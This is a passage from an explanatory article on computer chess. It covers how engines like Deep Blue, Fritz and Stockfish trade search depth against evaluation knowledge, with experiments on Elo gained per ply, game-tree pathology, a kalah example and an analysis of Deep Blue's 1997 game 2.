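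This is a milder version of Shannon's type B strategy. The engine searches most moves less deeply, but it still looks at every move, so it avoids Shannon's worry about dropping a move because it looks bad at first. Long-term plans are again harder to find. The first move of such a plan captures and threatens nothing, and may even lower the evaluation for a while, as pushing the f-pawn would have done for X3D Fritz. An engine will sort such a move near the bottom of the list, and a shortened search is unlikely to show why it is good.

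In 1986, Marsland advised programmers to avoid methods for dropping unpromising moves because they were generally unreliable, though there was every incentive to find sounder ones. Twenty years later, null-move pruning and late-move reductions were standard in strong engines. Engines turned out to play better when they searched several plies deeper and occasionally missed something than when they searched more thoroughly at a shallower depth.

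### Deep Blue and the engines that overtook it

In the meantime, the dependable way to search deeper was to build a faster machine. Marsland and Björnsson write that extra speed made even programs with elementary chess knowledge play reasonably well. The 1980 world computer championship was an early example. According to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*, Belle, which had special chess hardware, tied for first with Chaos, one of the last programs to search only selected moves. Belle won the playoff convincingly.

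The 1997 version of Deep Blue was an IBM computer with 30 processors and 480 chips designed only for chess, 16 to each processor. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others. Those searched a few plies more and passed their positions to the chips, which usually searched the last four or five plies and then did the quiescence search.

Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so all 480 could in theory manage about a billion. During the match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million a second in searches longer than a minute. The average was about 100 million when there were long forcing lines and close to 200 million in quiet positions. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors because an engine learns what it can skip only after it has searched the first move. In the designers' test with 24 chips, the machine ran 18 times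 as fast as with one chip in quiet positions, but only 7 times as fast in positions with many forcing lines.

In three minutes, Deep Blue searched around 23 billion positions, following every line to an average of 12.2 plies. It followed forcing lines much further. Campbell and colleagues later ran two positions from the match, one of which had looked quiet, on a smaller version of the machine. At a nominal depth of 12 plies, the longest lines reached an estimated 29 to 40 plies. The team could measure only the part of the search that ran in software, which went up to 24 plies, and estimated the rest from simulations.

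Deep Blue also had a pruning rule based on the assumption that a good move is best played early. When the machine reached a position that it could have reached sooner by choosing a different move, it dropped the line. The rule rarely made much difference, but the designers saw noticeable benefits in somewhat blocked positions with few pieces, where an engine can otherwise waste most of its search on moving pieces back and forth.

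Later engines searched deeper while examining far fewer positions a second. Deep Fritz, which played the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, ran on ordinary Intel processors and examined about 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average. It reached 17 to 18 plies in the middle of the game. The two engines' depths are not quite comparable, since Deep Blue's 12.2 plies covered every line and Deep Fritz cut many of its lines short.

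Pocket Fritz 4 ran on a mobile phone and examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, around 6,000 times fewer than Deep Blue. In August 2009 it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. That result corresponds to a rating of 2898, higher than any person's at the time, though it comes from only ten games against players well below the world elite. At three minutes a move, Pocket Fritz could examine about 3.6 million positions, enough for an ideal alpha-beta search to look eight plies ahead. Much of its strength must have come from selective search and a better evaluation function, but we can't tell from the tournament result how much each contributed.

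By 2015, engines running on cheap hardware could routinely search 20 plies deep, about a quarter of an average game. For *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, Acher and Esnault (2016) had the engine Stockfish search 270 million positions to that depth, at about six seconds each on a basic machine.

### Measuring the value of a ply

In 1982 Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, measured what extra depth is worth by having Belle play against itself, with one side searching exactly one ply deeper than the other. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviews this experiment and the ones that followed. Thompson covered depths from 3 to 8 plies, with 20 games for each pair of depths. The deeper side was on average 246 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 80 percent, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking with depth.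 A year later Condon and Thompson played 300 games at depths from 4 to 9 plies and found an average gain of 217 points per ply, with a slight hint of a decline from the sixth ply onward.

Several other chess programs also gained around 200 points a ply. This was surprising, because most people expected each ply to add less than the one before, as it did in checkers and Othello programs.

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that the gain from each extra ply did shrink, but that the programs' mistakes hid the decline. Chess programs searching up to nine plies still made a high percentage of errors, so an extra ply always had many to correct. Self-play games were also unusually long, which gave the shallower side more chances to go wrong. In a related paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns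 and Schaeffer (1997) called the steady gains misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs. In 480 games against itself, however, their own program, The Turk, gained about 200 points a ply, and the deeper side's scores rose from the sixth ply onward.

Heinz thought that none of these experiments had enough games to settle the question. For example, if the deeper side scores 75 percent in a 20-game match, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 percent, which is a gain of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz calculated that detecting a decline would take at least 1,000 games per match.

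He then played them with Fritz 6, a commercial engine. Each match had between 1,050 and 3,000 games, and each opening position was used twice, with the colours reversed the second time.

| Depths (plies) | Wins for the deeper side | Draws | Score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 71% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 73% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 69% | 137 |
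| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 66% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 66% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 64% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 62% | 84 |

The gain from each extra ply fell by about half. The deeper side kept losing about 11 percent of the games, but more and more of its wins turned into draws. Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that the gains beyond nine plies were smaller than those at six to eight, though he couldn't say by how much. Haworth recalculated the statistics in *Self-Play* (2002) and found stronger evidence of the decline than Heinz had claimed.

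In "Crafty Goes Deep" (1997), Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had Hyatt's engine Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies and recorded how often one more ply changed the move it preferred. The rate stayed at around 15 to 17 percent from the ninth ply to the fourteenth. Such changes should have become rare if deeper searching were running out of things to find. Heinz (1999), in *Experimental Results*, describes a repeat of the test with another engine, DarkThought, on the 343 positions left after removing duplicates. The rate was again about 15 percent, and it stayed there when he later extended the search to 16 plies.

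A changed move is not always a better one, because engines often switch back and forth between two moves with nearly equal scores, preferring one at even depths and the other at odd depths. Heinz therefore also counted "fresh" moves, which had not been the engine's choice at any earlier depth. They made up 30 to 50 percent of the changes in both engines, however deep the search. The engines were still finding new moves at 14 plies, though the falling gains for Fritz 6 suggest that by then the typical new move was worth less.

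The test positions may also have mattered. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three engines on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the decline in the value of each extra ply depended on how good the engine's evaluation function was, how far ahead one side was and, to some extent, the phase of the game, so there may be no single figure for what a ply is worth.

Diogo Ferreira's *The Impact of Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013) found that a much stronger engine, Houdini, gained about 66 points a ply between depths of 6 and 20. This isn't directly comparable with Belle's 246 because Belle examined nearly every move at each depth, so an extra ply added a lot of work. Houdini cut most of its lines short, so an extra ply took much less work and revealed less. Measuring the gain for each doubling of speed or time avoids this problem. The few experiments that did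 so in the 1980s and 1990s found gains of 109 and 156 points per doubling.

### Why self-play exaggerates the gain

These Elo figures from Belle, The Turk and Fritz 6 all come from engines playing copies of themselves, which probably overstates the value of an extra ply against other opponents.

The two copies have the same evaluation function, so they differ only in what the extra ply reveals. When the shallower copy picks a move because of an eight-ply line, the deeper copy has usually searched the same line one ply further, so it is very well placed to refute that move. If the last ply changed the deeper copy's move 15 percent of the time, as it did for Crafty and DarkThought, it would do so about ten times in a 66-move game, a typical length in Heinz's matches. Even if only a few of those changes matter, the shallower copy has no advantage to offset them.

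Self-play also fails to reveal weaknesses that both copies of an engine share because they use the same evaluation function. If an engine underestimates an isolated pawn at eight plies, it will probably do so at nine. Both copies make this mistake, so it does not affect the score. Anti-computer play exploited such errors. Against Kasparov, one could decide the game, and the extra ply would not have helped.

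Estimates that do not rest on self-play alone are lower. Levy and Newborn estimated that each extra ply added 50 to 70 rating points, around a quarter of what Belle gained per ply in games against itself.

### A recent engine with a different kind of search

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the value of search against an outside opponent. Braun's engine learned chess in two and a half days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, by playing 3.25 million games against itself. It has no fixed search depth and does not use alpha-beta. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree one line at a time:

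1. Starting from the current position, the engine picks a move by weighing how well each move has done so far against how promising its neural network considers it and how rarely the engine has tried it. It does the same for the opponent's reply, and continues until it reaches a position it has not seen.
2. The neural network scores that position.
3. The engine adds the score to the running average of every move along the line.

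The engine repeats this many times and prefers the moves it has visited most. In alpha-beta search, a single strong reply determines a move's value, but here it lowers the move's average, so the engine visits that move less and less.

Braun played the engine against Stockfish 13, limiting Stockfish to a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games from 50 openings, with each side playing both colours. The ratings apply only within this test.

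| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (the network's first choice) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points either way, which is too little to explain the decline. The last tenfold increase added about 41 points per doubling. Part of the decline may be technical. At the two highest settings, the engine followed several lines at once and had to choose the moves in each without the results of the others. But more games were also drawn, as had happened with Fritz 6. At 100,000 searches a move, 56 of the 100 games against the stronger version of Stockfish were draws.

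## Why a short search repeated every move can defeat a long plan

Deep Blue searched about 12 plies ahead in 1997 and Deep Fritz 17 or 18 in 2006, but an average game lasts about 80. A patient player could still make a plan that would succeed 30 or 40 plies later, too far ahead for either engine to search. But an engine searches again before every move, and there is usually some warning before a plan succeeds, so the engine can stop a plan without having seen the end of it.

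### A search window that moves with the game

Suppose an engine searches 12 plies ahead. It finds the line that is best for both sides but plays only the first move of that line. After the opponent replies, it searches 12 plies from the new position, so it looks two plies further into the game. By its tenth move it has looked as far as ply 30, and in a 40-move game it searches 40 times.

The far end of each line is a rough guess, but the engine can revise it. Its own sixth move in a line is 11 plies deep, and before playing that move the engine will search five more times, each time looking further past it.

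Searching more often can make up for searching less deeply. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) describes path-finding experiments on maps from commercial computer games. The program looked a certain number of steps ahead and then took all of those steps before searching again, so looking fewer steps ahead meant searching more often. Shallow searches sometimes did better than deep ones, partly because they were repeated more often and partly because of how the program learned from earlier searches. A chess engine doesn't face this trade-off, since it searches to its full depth before every move.

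The moving window explains how an engine notices a plan late in the game, but not why it should be in a good position by then. That takes a further argument:

1. Most long plans need intermediate gains. An attack on the king, for example, needs open lines, active pieces, and enough space to bring those pieces across the board.
2. These gains come within the engine's search depth before the plan succeeds. They appear as threats to win something or as changes in the evaluation, for instance when the opponent's rook gets an open file.
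3. An engine that keeps winning the contests over these gains usually has the better position by the time the plan was supposed to succeed.

If all this is true, an engine can defeat a plan without identifying it. It might take control of a file because that is worth a fifth of a pawn in its evaluation function, and so prevent an attack that needed the file.

### A short search in kalah

Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, gives a simple example in the essay *Against long term thinking*. In the board game kalah, each player has a row of holes containing stones and a store for captured ones. A player picks up all the stones in one hole and drops them one at a time into the holes that follow, including the player's own store. The game ends when one player's row is empty. In the essay's version, that player then collects all the stones left on the board, whereas *Solving Kalah* (Irving, Donkers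 and Uiterwijk, 2000) analyses a version in which the opponent collects them. Under either rule, this final collection can outweigh many small captures.

Irving wrote a kalah program in high school that searched by brute force. At first it looked four or five moves ahead, and people beat it easily. It won a few stones along the way, while they planned for the end of the game and won many more there. Irving then made it fast enough to look seven or eight moves ahead. A typical game lasts 20 to 30 moves, so the program still couldn't see the end until late in the game, but it now won every time by a wide margin.

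The program still counted only the points it could win within its search. Irving's explanation is that the player with more control of the board tends to win the points at the far end of an eight-move search. A player with many safe options at move 5 is more likely to win points in moves 6 to 8. By choosing moves that led to points late in the window, the program also chose moves that gave it control. When the end of the game came within its search, it was already in a position to take the windfall.

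This is one person's recollection, and Irving doesn't say how many games the program played or how good its opponents were. The later paper also gives a reason to question whether points stand in for control. Irving and colleagues worked out the result of every reachable position in a smaller version of kalah, with four holes a side and three stones in each. Among the positions where the first player led by four captured stones to two, 10,341 were lost for the first player and only 6,500 were won. The few positions where the first player led by five to none were all lost too. They concluded that the difference in captures might not be a good guide to who is winning.

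These results are consistent with the essay. The smaller game's figures compare points already captured in every reachable position, including those that follow terrible moves. Irving's program compared points after both sides had played their best moves for eight more turns, so a lead that the opponent could win back within those turns didn't count. When the program looked only four or five moves ahead, it was much closer to just counting captures, and it lost.

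A position in standard kalah has about four legal moves, so without pruning, a five-move search covers about 1,000 lines, and searching three moves deeper raises that to about 65,000. Eight moves are about a quarter of an average kalah game, while Deep Blue's 12 plies were about 15 percent of an average chess game.

### A slow attack on the king

Consider an invented position in which locked pawns fill the centre. Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g6 and h7, and White's is on g1 with a rook beside it on f1. White has a plan that takes eight moves:

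1. The king steps up to g2.
2. The rook goes to h1, behind the h-pawn.
3. The h-pawn advances to h4.
4. It advances again, to h5.
5. It takes the pawn on g6, and Black's h-pawn takes back. This opens the h-file.
6. The queen goes to d2.
7. The queen goes to h6.
8. The queen goes to h8, protected by the rook, and gives checkmate.

Black moves first, so the checkmate comes on ply 16. In a real game Black might have a quick defence, but this example assumes that Black's pieces are far away and that defending takes five moves, including the recapture on g6. The table covers three engines playing Black that start defending only when their search reaches the checkmate.

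| Search depth | First sees the checkmate | Moves left to defend | Can it defend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plies | After four moves by each side | 4 | No |
| 12 plies | After two moves by each side | 6 | Yes |
| 14 plies | After one move by each side | 7 | Yes |

None of the engines could find the checkmate at the start. The two that search deeper survive because they find it in time, while the 8-ply engine will probably start giving up pieces to delay it, as the programs Berliner watched did.

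How many moves ahead an engine sees a threat depends on its search depth, not on the length of the plan. An engine that searches 12 plies sees a checkmate six moves before it happens, whether White's plan takes 16 plies or 60. Making a plan longer therefore doesn't help White unless the defence also takes longer. In game 3 between Kasparov and X3D Fritz, the defence did take longer. If Fritz searched 14 plies, it first saw around move 36 that it would lose the a6 pawn seven moves later, too late for the counterattack it needed.

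So far the engines in the example have ignored the intermediate gains. Suppose their evaluation functions also subtract something for an open file in front of the king. The exchange on g6 comes on ply 10, so the 12-ply and 14-ply searches reach the open file at once. The 8-ply search reaches it after one move by each side, when the checkmate is still seven moves (14 plies) away, and that leaves enough time to defend. But the penalty has to be large enough. If it is only a fifth of a pawn and the engine can win a pawn on the other side of the board, the engine will take the pawn and let the attack continue.

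### Control without chess knowledge

An engine's score can reflect control even if its evaluation function contains no chess knowledge. Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess program use random numbers as evaluations. It played random moves when it searched one ply, but its play improved rapidly when it searched deeper.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes a further test, in which the program counted material and added a random number worth less than a pawn. Searching five plies, it scored 63 percent against a program that only counted material. When captures were followed to the end before material was counted, the random numbers raised the score to 97 percent.

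A short search repeated every move can defeat a long plan because minimax tends to choose positions where the opponent has few choices. Suppose White can choose between a move that leaves Black 5 replies and a move that leaves Black 20, and the program gives each of the 25 resulting positions a random score. Black will pick the lowest score. The lowest of the 25 is four times as likely to be in the group of 20, so White plays the move that restricts Black 80 percent of the time. When it is White's turn again deeper in the search, White picks the highest score, and having more choices makes a high score more likely.

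Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*. If one move never leaves White with fewer choices, or Black with more, than another move does at the same point in the search, a program using random scores is at least as likely to choose the first move. They cite an analysis by Hartmann that found a strong correlation between the number of moves chess players had available and the proportion of games they won.

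The theorem applies only when one move is at least as good as another in this respect at every level, which is not true of most pairs of moves in a real game. To prove that searching deeper helps, Levene and Fenner also had to assume that good moves keep giving a player more choices later on. Still, the chess experiments support the kalah explanation. A program without any concept of control tends to move toward it, because control affects the scores the program can reach a few plies later.

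### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, in an infinite class of artificial games, a program's choices become closer to random the deeper it searches, unless it can search all the way to the end. Researchers call this game-tree pathology. Until about 1980, nearly everyone had assumed that searching deeper leads to better decisions.

Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions because minimax can magnify errors in the evaluation function. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives a simple example. Every position is either won or lost, and the evaluation function gets each one wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. White has two moves, and the program searches one ply deeper instead of scoring the current position directly.

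| White's two moves | How the program gets it wrong | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | It misjudges both | 1% |
| One wins and one loses | It misjudges the winning move but not the losing one | 9% |
| Both lose | It misjudges at least one | 19% |

The extra ply helps when White has a winning move but hurts when White has none, and the harm grows with the number of moves. If White had 35 losing moves, about the number of legal moves in an average chess position, the program would mistake at least one of them for a winning move about 97 percent of the time, and the lost position would look won. After a few more plies, every move gets the same score, and the program has to choose at random.

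Nau tested this on two versions of a simple game in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983). Each square of a board belongs to one of the two players. They take turns dividing the board into equal sections and keeping one, and the owner of the last remaining square wins. In P-games, each square's owner is random. In N-games, Nau gave every possible move a random value of +1 or −1, and the sum of the values of the moves leading to a square decided its owner, so positions close together in the game tree had similar strength. The program scored a position by counting how many of the remaining squares belonged to each player.

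The table gives the share of correct decisions in games that lasted seven moves, with five choices at each. Each decision was between a winning and a losing move, so a random choice would have been right half the time.

| Search depth (plies) | P-games | N-games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

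Each figure comes from 3,200 games, so the decline in the P-games is too large to be due to chance. At six plies the program searches almost to the end of the game, where its count is exact. With only two choices at each move, even P-games showed no pathology, and accuracy rose from 76 percent at one ply to 81 percent at five.

### Why chess is mostly different

Chess programs clearly get stronger when they search deeper, even though chess has far more than five choices per move, a number that might suggest deep search would fail badly. Several explanations have been proposed.

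The explanation most researchers accept is that neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other. A move changes the place of one piece, so a player who is losing before the move is usually losing by a similar amount after most of the alternatives. Nau's N-games have this property, but his P-games do not. An engine's errors are also similar in neighbouring positions, so if it overrates a player's attack in one position, it will probably overrate it in the next. The 97 percent figure above depends on 35 independent chances to make a mistake, and in chess those chances are not independent.

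Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who invented the P-game, offered a different explanation. In his model, searching deeper led to worse decisions unless the evaluation function's errors shrank by more than half with each extra ply. But the problem disappeared when some lines ended early, as chess games do when someone blunders into checkmate. Checkmate gives an engine an exact result instead of an estimate, and a deeper search finds more of these exact results.

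Chess seems to be full of such traps. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used deep Stockfish searches to examine positions where one side stood better. In about 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternative moves gave the advantage to the other side. This probably overstates the danger, because a drop from slightly better to slightly worse counted as much as losing a queen. But the result still means that a player following a long plan has many chances to go wrong, and an engine will punish any mistake within its search depth.

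Luštrek's explanation is that chess scores can take many values, while the P-game model allows only wins and losses. If scores vary by degrees, an engine may mistake a slight advantage for a slight disadvantage, but it will rarely mistake a hopeless position for a won one. Minimax can then reduce errors. Suppose White's best move is worth 1.0 and the next best 0.8, but the engine scores them at 0.7 and 0.9. It scores the position at 0.9, which is closer to the true value of 1.0 than 0.7 is, because the overrated move made up for the underrated one. Sometimes the errors combine to make the score worse, but in Luštrek's model they helped more often than they hurt.

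These explanations may be incomplete. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko studied endings with a king and rook against a king, and found that similar neighbouring positions and many chances to blunder were not enough to explain minimax's success. Zuckerman and colleagues explain that deeper search in these endings could make the scores less accurate but the moves better. The scores all shifted in roughly the same direction, so the best move still scored highest.

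Real chess isn't entirely free of pathology either. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports it in chess endgames, in the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile game for one player) and in a modified form of kalah. In the chess endgames, deeper search helped overall but made the decision worse in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions. In kalah, pathology appeared throughout the game when players had enough choices. But the researchers had changed the rules so that every game lasted a fixed number of moves, which removed the windfall, and players could pass by choosing an empty hole. We therefore can't conclude from this result that Irving's program would have played worse by looking further ahead.

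Monte Carlo tree search, which Braun's engine uses, can also choose worse moves when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even with a perfect evaluation, in an artificial game where every wrong move loses. Their proof applies only if the program divides its search among the moves almost regardless of their scores, but they found the problem in a wider range of settings in experiments.

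### When the moving window fails

The moving window doesn't help if the opponent's plan has no intermediate effects that the search can detect. Kasparov's preparations against X3D Fritz threatened nothing for a long time and hardly changed the score. Fritz's possible moves also scored about the same, so it had little basis for choosing between them. This resembles the ties in Nau's artificial games, although the cause is different. An engine that is ahead on material has a similar problem against a fortress, a defensive set-up that it can't break, because it keeps its lead in every line it searches.

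Searching again also can't undo an earlier commitment. An engine that puts a knight on a bad square can usually bring it back, losing two moves. But pawns can't move backward, so Fritz was stuck with its weak pawn on a5. Exchanging the wrong pieces or locking the centre can be just as permanent.

A short search can win even when moves are permanent. Every move in kalah is permanent, since positions never repeat and captured stones never return to the board, and Irving's program still won. A short search can fail when a permanent move looks good for the whole length of the search and does its harm later. An engine that searches 12 plies gets six moves of warning, but that doesn't help if the only good defence was a pawn move it lost the chance to play ten moves earlier.

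The remaining weakness is an evaluation function that is wrong in the same direction at every depth. If it overrates every move by half a pawn, the engine still picks the right one. But it may misjudge only one kind of move, as X3D Fritz misjudged pawn moves in front of its own king. Suppose pushing the f-pawn is worth a full pawn in the long run but scores −0.5, while a harmless rook move scores zero. If the resulting attack wins nothing for 20 plies, an engine searching 8, 12 or 14 plies will prefer the rook move every time. Searching again before every move doesn't help until the gain comes within the search depth, which may never happen if the engine keeps moving the rook.

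## How evaluation brought long-term judgement into a short search

If an engine scores one kind of move wrongly at every depth, its programmers can correct the score directly. Suppose they change the score for pushing the f-pawn from −0.5 to +0.3. An engine searching 8 plies will then push the pawn, even though the whole attack that follows is beyond its search depth.

A score can stand in for later events because similar positions tend to turn out in similar ways. A passed pawn, for example, may need fifteen more moves to become a queen, and the opponent may well stop it. If one such pawn in ten eventually forces the opponent to give up a rook (5 points) and the other nine gain nothing, the average gain is half a point. That is a sensible bonus, and the engine can add it without searching those fifteen moves.

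Some of these judgements are close to certain. Suppose Black has only a king and pawns left, with the king on b4, and White has a pawn on h4 with a clear path. With White to move, the pawn needs four moves to become a queen, while the king needs six to reach h8. The queen appears on ply 7, but an engine can add most of its value to the evaluation immediately by comparing the two distances.

According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation*, an engine that knew the true value of every position would need to search only one ply. Every position would score as a win, a loss or a draw, and the engine would pick a move with the best result. Real evaluation functions are far from this, but each improvement lets the score capture more of what the engine would otherwise have to find by searching.

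### Adding king safety to a weighted sum

The simplest evaluation function is a weighted sum like Shannon's. This one has four terms:

score = M + 0.1 × L − 0.5 × I − 0.5 × F

Each term is White's value minus Black's. M is material, L is the number of legal moves a side would have if it were its turn, and I is the number of isolated pawns. F measures king safety by counting the files without a friendly pawn among the king's file and the two beside it.

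In the following invented position, White is about to castle, which moves the king two squares toward a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side.

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | e1 | e2 | a1, h1 | a2, c2, e4, f2, g2, h2 |
| Black | g8 | e7 | a8, f8 | a7, b7, e5, f7, g7, h7 |

White can castle kingside, behind the f-, g- and h-pawns, or queenside, where only the c-pawn would shelter the king. The engine compares these two moves with a one-ply search.

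| Term | Castle kingside | Castle queenside |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0 | 0 |
| Legal moves | −0.1 (30 against 31) | +0.6 (37 against 31) |
| Isolated pawns | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Score without king safety** | **−1.1** | **−0.4** |
| King safety | 0 | −1.0 |
| **Score with king safety** | **−1.1** | **−1.4** |

Without the king-safety term, the engine castles on the queenside, mainly because that puts a rook on the open d-file, where it has many more moves. With the term, it castles on the kingside at the same search depth. Black would need many moves to bring the queen and rooks over and attack the king on c1, so even a 12-ply search might not be deep enough to show the harm.

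The weight of the penalty matters as much as the idea behind it. If the penalty were below 0.35 per file, the total for the two missing pawns would be less than the 0.7 that White gains in mobility, and the engine would castle queenside anyway. Much of the work on evaluation functions went into setting weights like this one.

Lai describes the nine parts that Stockfish's evaluation had by 2015. Many of them refine Shannon's terms. For example, Stockfish did not count a square as available to a bishop if an enemy pawn controlled it, and it valued a pair of bishops at more than twice one bishop. Other parts scored threats against undefended pieces, safe empty squares on a player's own side, and combinations of pieces that often end in a draw.

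### What Deep Blue's designers put into the score

The chips in Deep Blue did far more than count pieces. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed them, explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that the team first tried to build the fastest machine possible, then changed its priorities for two reasons. In 1984 David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program of comparable strength, 4–0 because he knew what it did badly. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, worked out its weaknesses, and won the last two easily. People learn during a match, so a gap in the machine's knowledge does more harm in game 6 than in game 1.

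Hsu put as much chess knowledge as possible on the 1997 chip and treated speed as secondary. His conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, list evaluation terms from chess books and further terms to deal with "every known computer weaknesses". The books weren't enough because they are written for people, who don't need to be warned against some of the odd things that engines do.

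The team also prepared for weaknesses that nobody had found yet. Software could change the weight of each feature separately, and the team changed weights between games of the 1997 match. Hsu liked this arrangement because he only had to know whether a feature mattered, not how to play chess well. The chip also had a connection for extra hardware that could recognize new features, but the team did not use it in the match.

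Campbell and colleagues put the number of features at over 8,000, up from about 6,400 in the 1996 version. Many are simple, such as a particular piece on a particular square, but others combine a lot of information. To score king safety, the chip looked at which pieces were attacking the king, how sound its pawn shelter was, whether enemy pawns were advancing on it, and who controlled the squares around it. Before the king had castled, the chip calculated this score three times, once for castling on each side and once for staying in the centre. It then combined the three scores according to how safe each place was and how easily the king could get there.

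In the castling example above, the engine's score reflects the weak queenside only once its search includes the castling move. Deep Blue's score could fall much earlier, when a pawn move damaged the side where the king was likely to go. Another part of the chip gave king safety less weight as pieces left the board.

Computing all this would have taken an ordinary computer up to 40,000 instructions per position. The chip saved time by evaluating in two stages. A fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the terms with the highest values, including a check for pawns that the enemy king could no longer catch. A slow evaluation took 11 cycles and covered subtler matters such as pins, trapped pieces and blockades. The chip skipped the slow evaluation if the fast score was far outside the range that could affect the choice of move. At realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions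 needed the slow evaluation.

A result from Hsu suggests how much this knowledge helped. In early 1997, a hardware bug and a reduced clock speed left a single Deep Blue chip running at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial programs on a PC. It won all ten games it played against two of those programs. In 40 games, including some with more chips, the Deep Blue hardware scored 95 percent, a lead of 300 to 500 rating points.

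The chips also searched differently from the commercial programs, so this wasn't a clean test of evaluation. Hsu did not take the rating lead seriously as a measure of real strength, because the chips repeatedly exploited the same serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs.

### Game 2 of the 1997 match

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. In game 2 he had Black and chose a closed line of the Ruy Lopez, the sort of position in which engines were thought to play aimlessly. Deep Blue locked the centre on move 16. On move 19 it pushed a pawn to a4, attacking Black's pawn on b5, and then waited 17 moves before exchanging the two pawns. In the meantime it put both its rooks on the a-file. It could have opened the file sooner, but Kasparov's rooks would then have been better placed to contest it.

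Before White's 36th move, material was level. Each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns. The obvious plan was to bring the queen to b6, and an engine that counted only material would have done it:

1. White's queen goes to b6, attacking the bishop on d6 and the pawn on a6.
2. Black defends the bishop with a rook.
3. White's a-pawn takes the pawn on b5.
4. Black's other rook attacks the queen.
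5. The queen takes the pawn on a6, and White is two pawns ahead.
6. Black pushes a pawn from e5 to e4.

The last move gives Black a lot in return for the two pawns. The pawn on e5 had been blocking Black's bishop, and once it moves, the bishop and queen both have open lines toward White's king.

Deep Blue exchanged pawns on b5 instead. It then had another chance to win material by bringing its queen to b6, but put its bishop on e4, directly in front of Black's pawn, so the pawn couldn't move and Black's bishop stayed shut in. White's queen and a rook then entered along the a-file, and Kasparov resigned on move 45.

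Kasparov and many others thought the bishop move was too sophisticated for a machine because it passed up a gain in material that the engine could calculate, and Kasparov suggested that a grandmaster had intervened. But an engine with a good evaluation function will pass up material whenever the other terms add up to more than the material is worth, just as the engine in the castling example gives up seven legal moves for a safer king.

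We can't tell from the moves alone how much Deep Blue relied on its evaluation here. Black's pawn push comes on ply 6, well within Deep Blue's ordinary depth of about 12 plies, and Deep Blue followed forcing lines to about 40 plies, so it may have calculated part of Black's attack instead of judging it from the position of the pieces. The evaluation still had to score the positions where those lines ended, and White would have been ahead on material in many of them.

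The game was also less perfect than it looked. On its 44th move, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square, and analysts found that Kasparov could have drawn in the final position by checking the king endlessly. Kasparov learned this from his friends the next morning.

### Teaching Fritz what to do when nothing is happening

Against Kasparov in 2003, X3D Fritz spent 25 moves shuffling its pieces. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005), its maker ChessBase began adding more chess knowledge to the engine around the beginning of 2004. Frederic Friedel of ChessBase explained that in quiet play, Fritz used to examine millions of positions, find that several moves scored almost the same, and pick one that was "a millionth of a pawn better". The move was usually playable, but no master would have chosen it.

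The new version favoured lines that ended with its pieces on better squares, such as a knight on a central square defended by a pawn. The knight may do nothing there for ten moves, but it will be well placed for most of what could happen later. This is a modest kind of planning. The engine still has no long-term goal, but its small preferences now lead it towards better positions, and they add up because it searches again at every move.

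Friedel expected the change to make Fritz somewhat weaker against other engines, because the extra calculation would slow its search. Such strength had once mattered commercially, when the aim was to beat the rival program Shredder by 52 percent to 48. But Fritz was not measurably weaker than its rivals. Veselin Topalov, then ranked third in the world, lost to it in 2004 and asked, "What have you done to Fritz?"

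### The dispute over search and knowledge

Friedel's worry was an old one. Ken Thompson, who built Belle, used to joke that no amount of knowledge could make up for losing one move of search depth. New evaluation terms take time to compute, so they make the search shallower. When an extra ply was worth over 200 rating points, as it was in Belle's games against itself, very few terms improved play enough to justify losing one.

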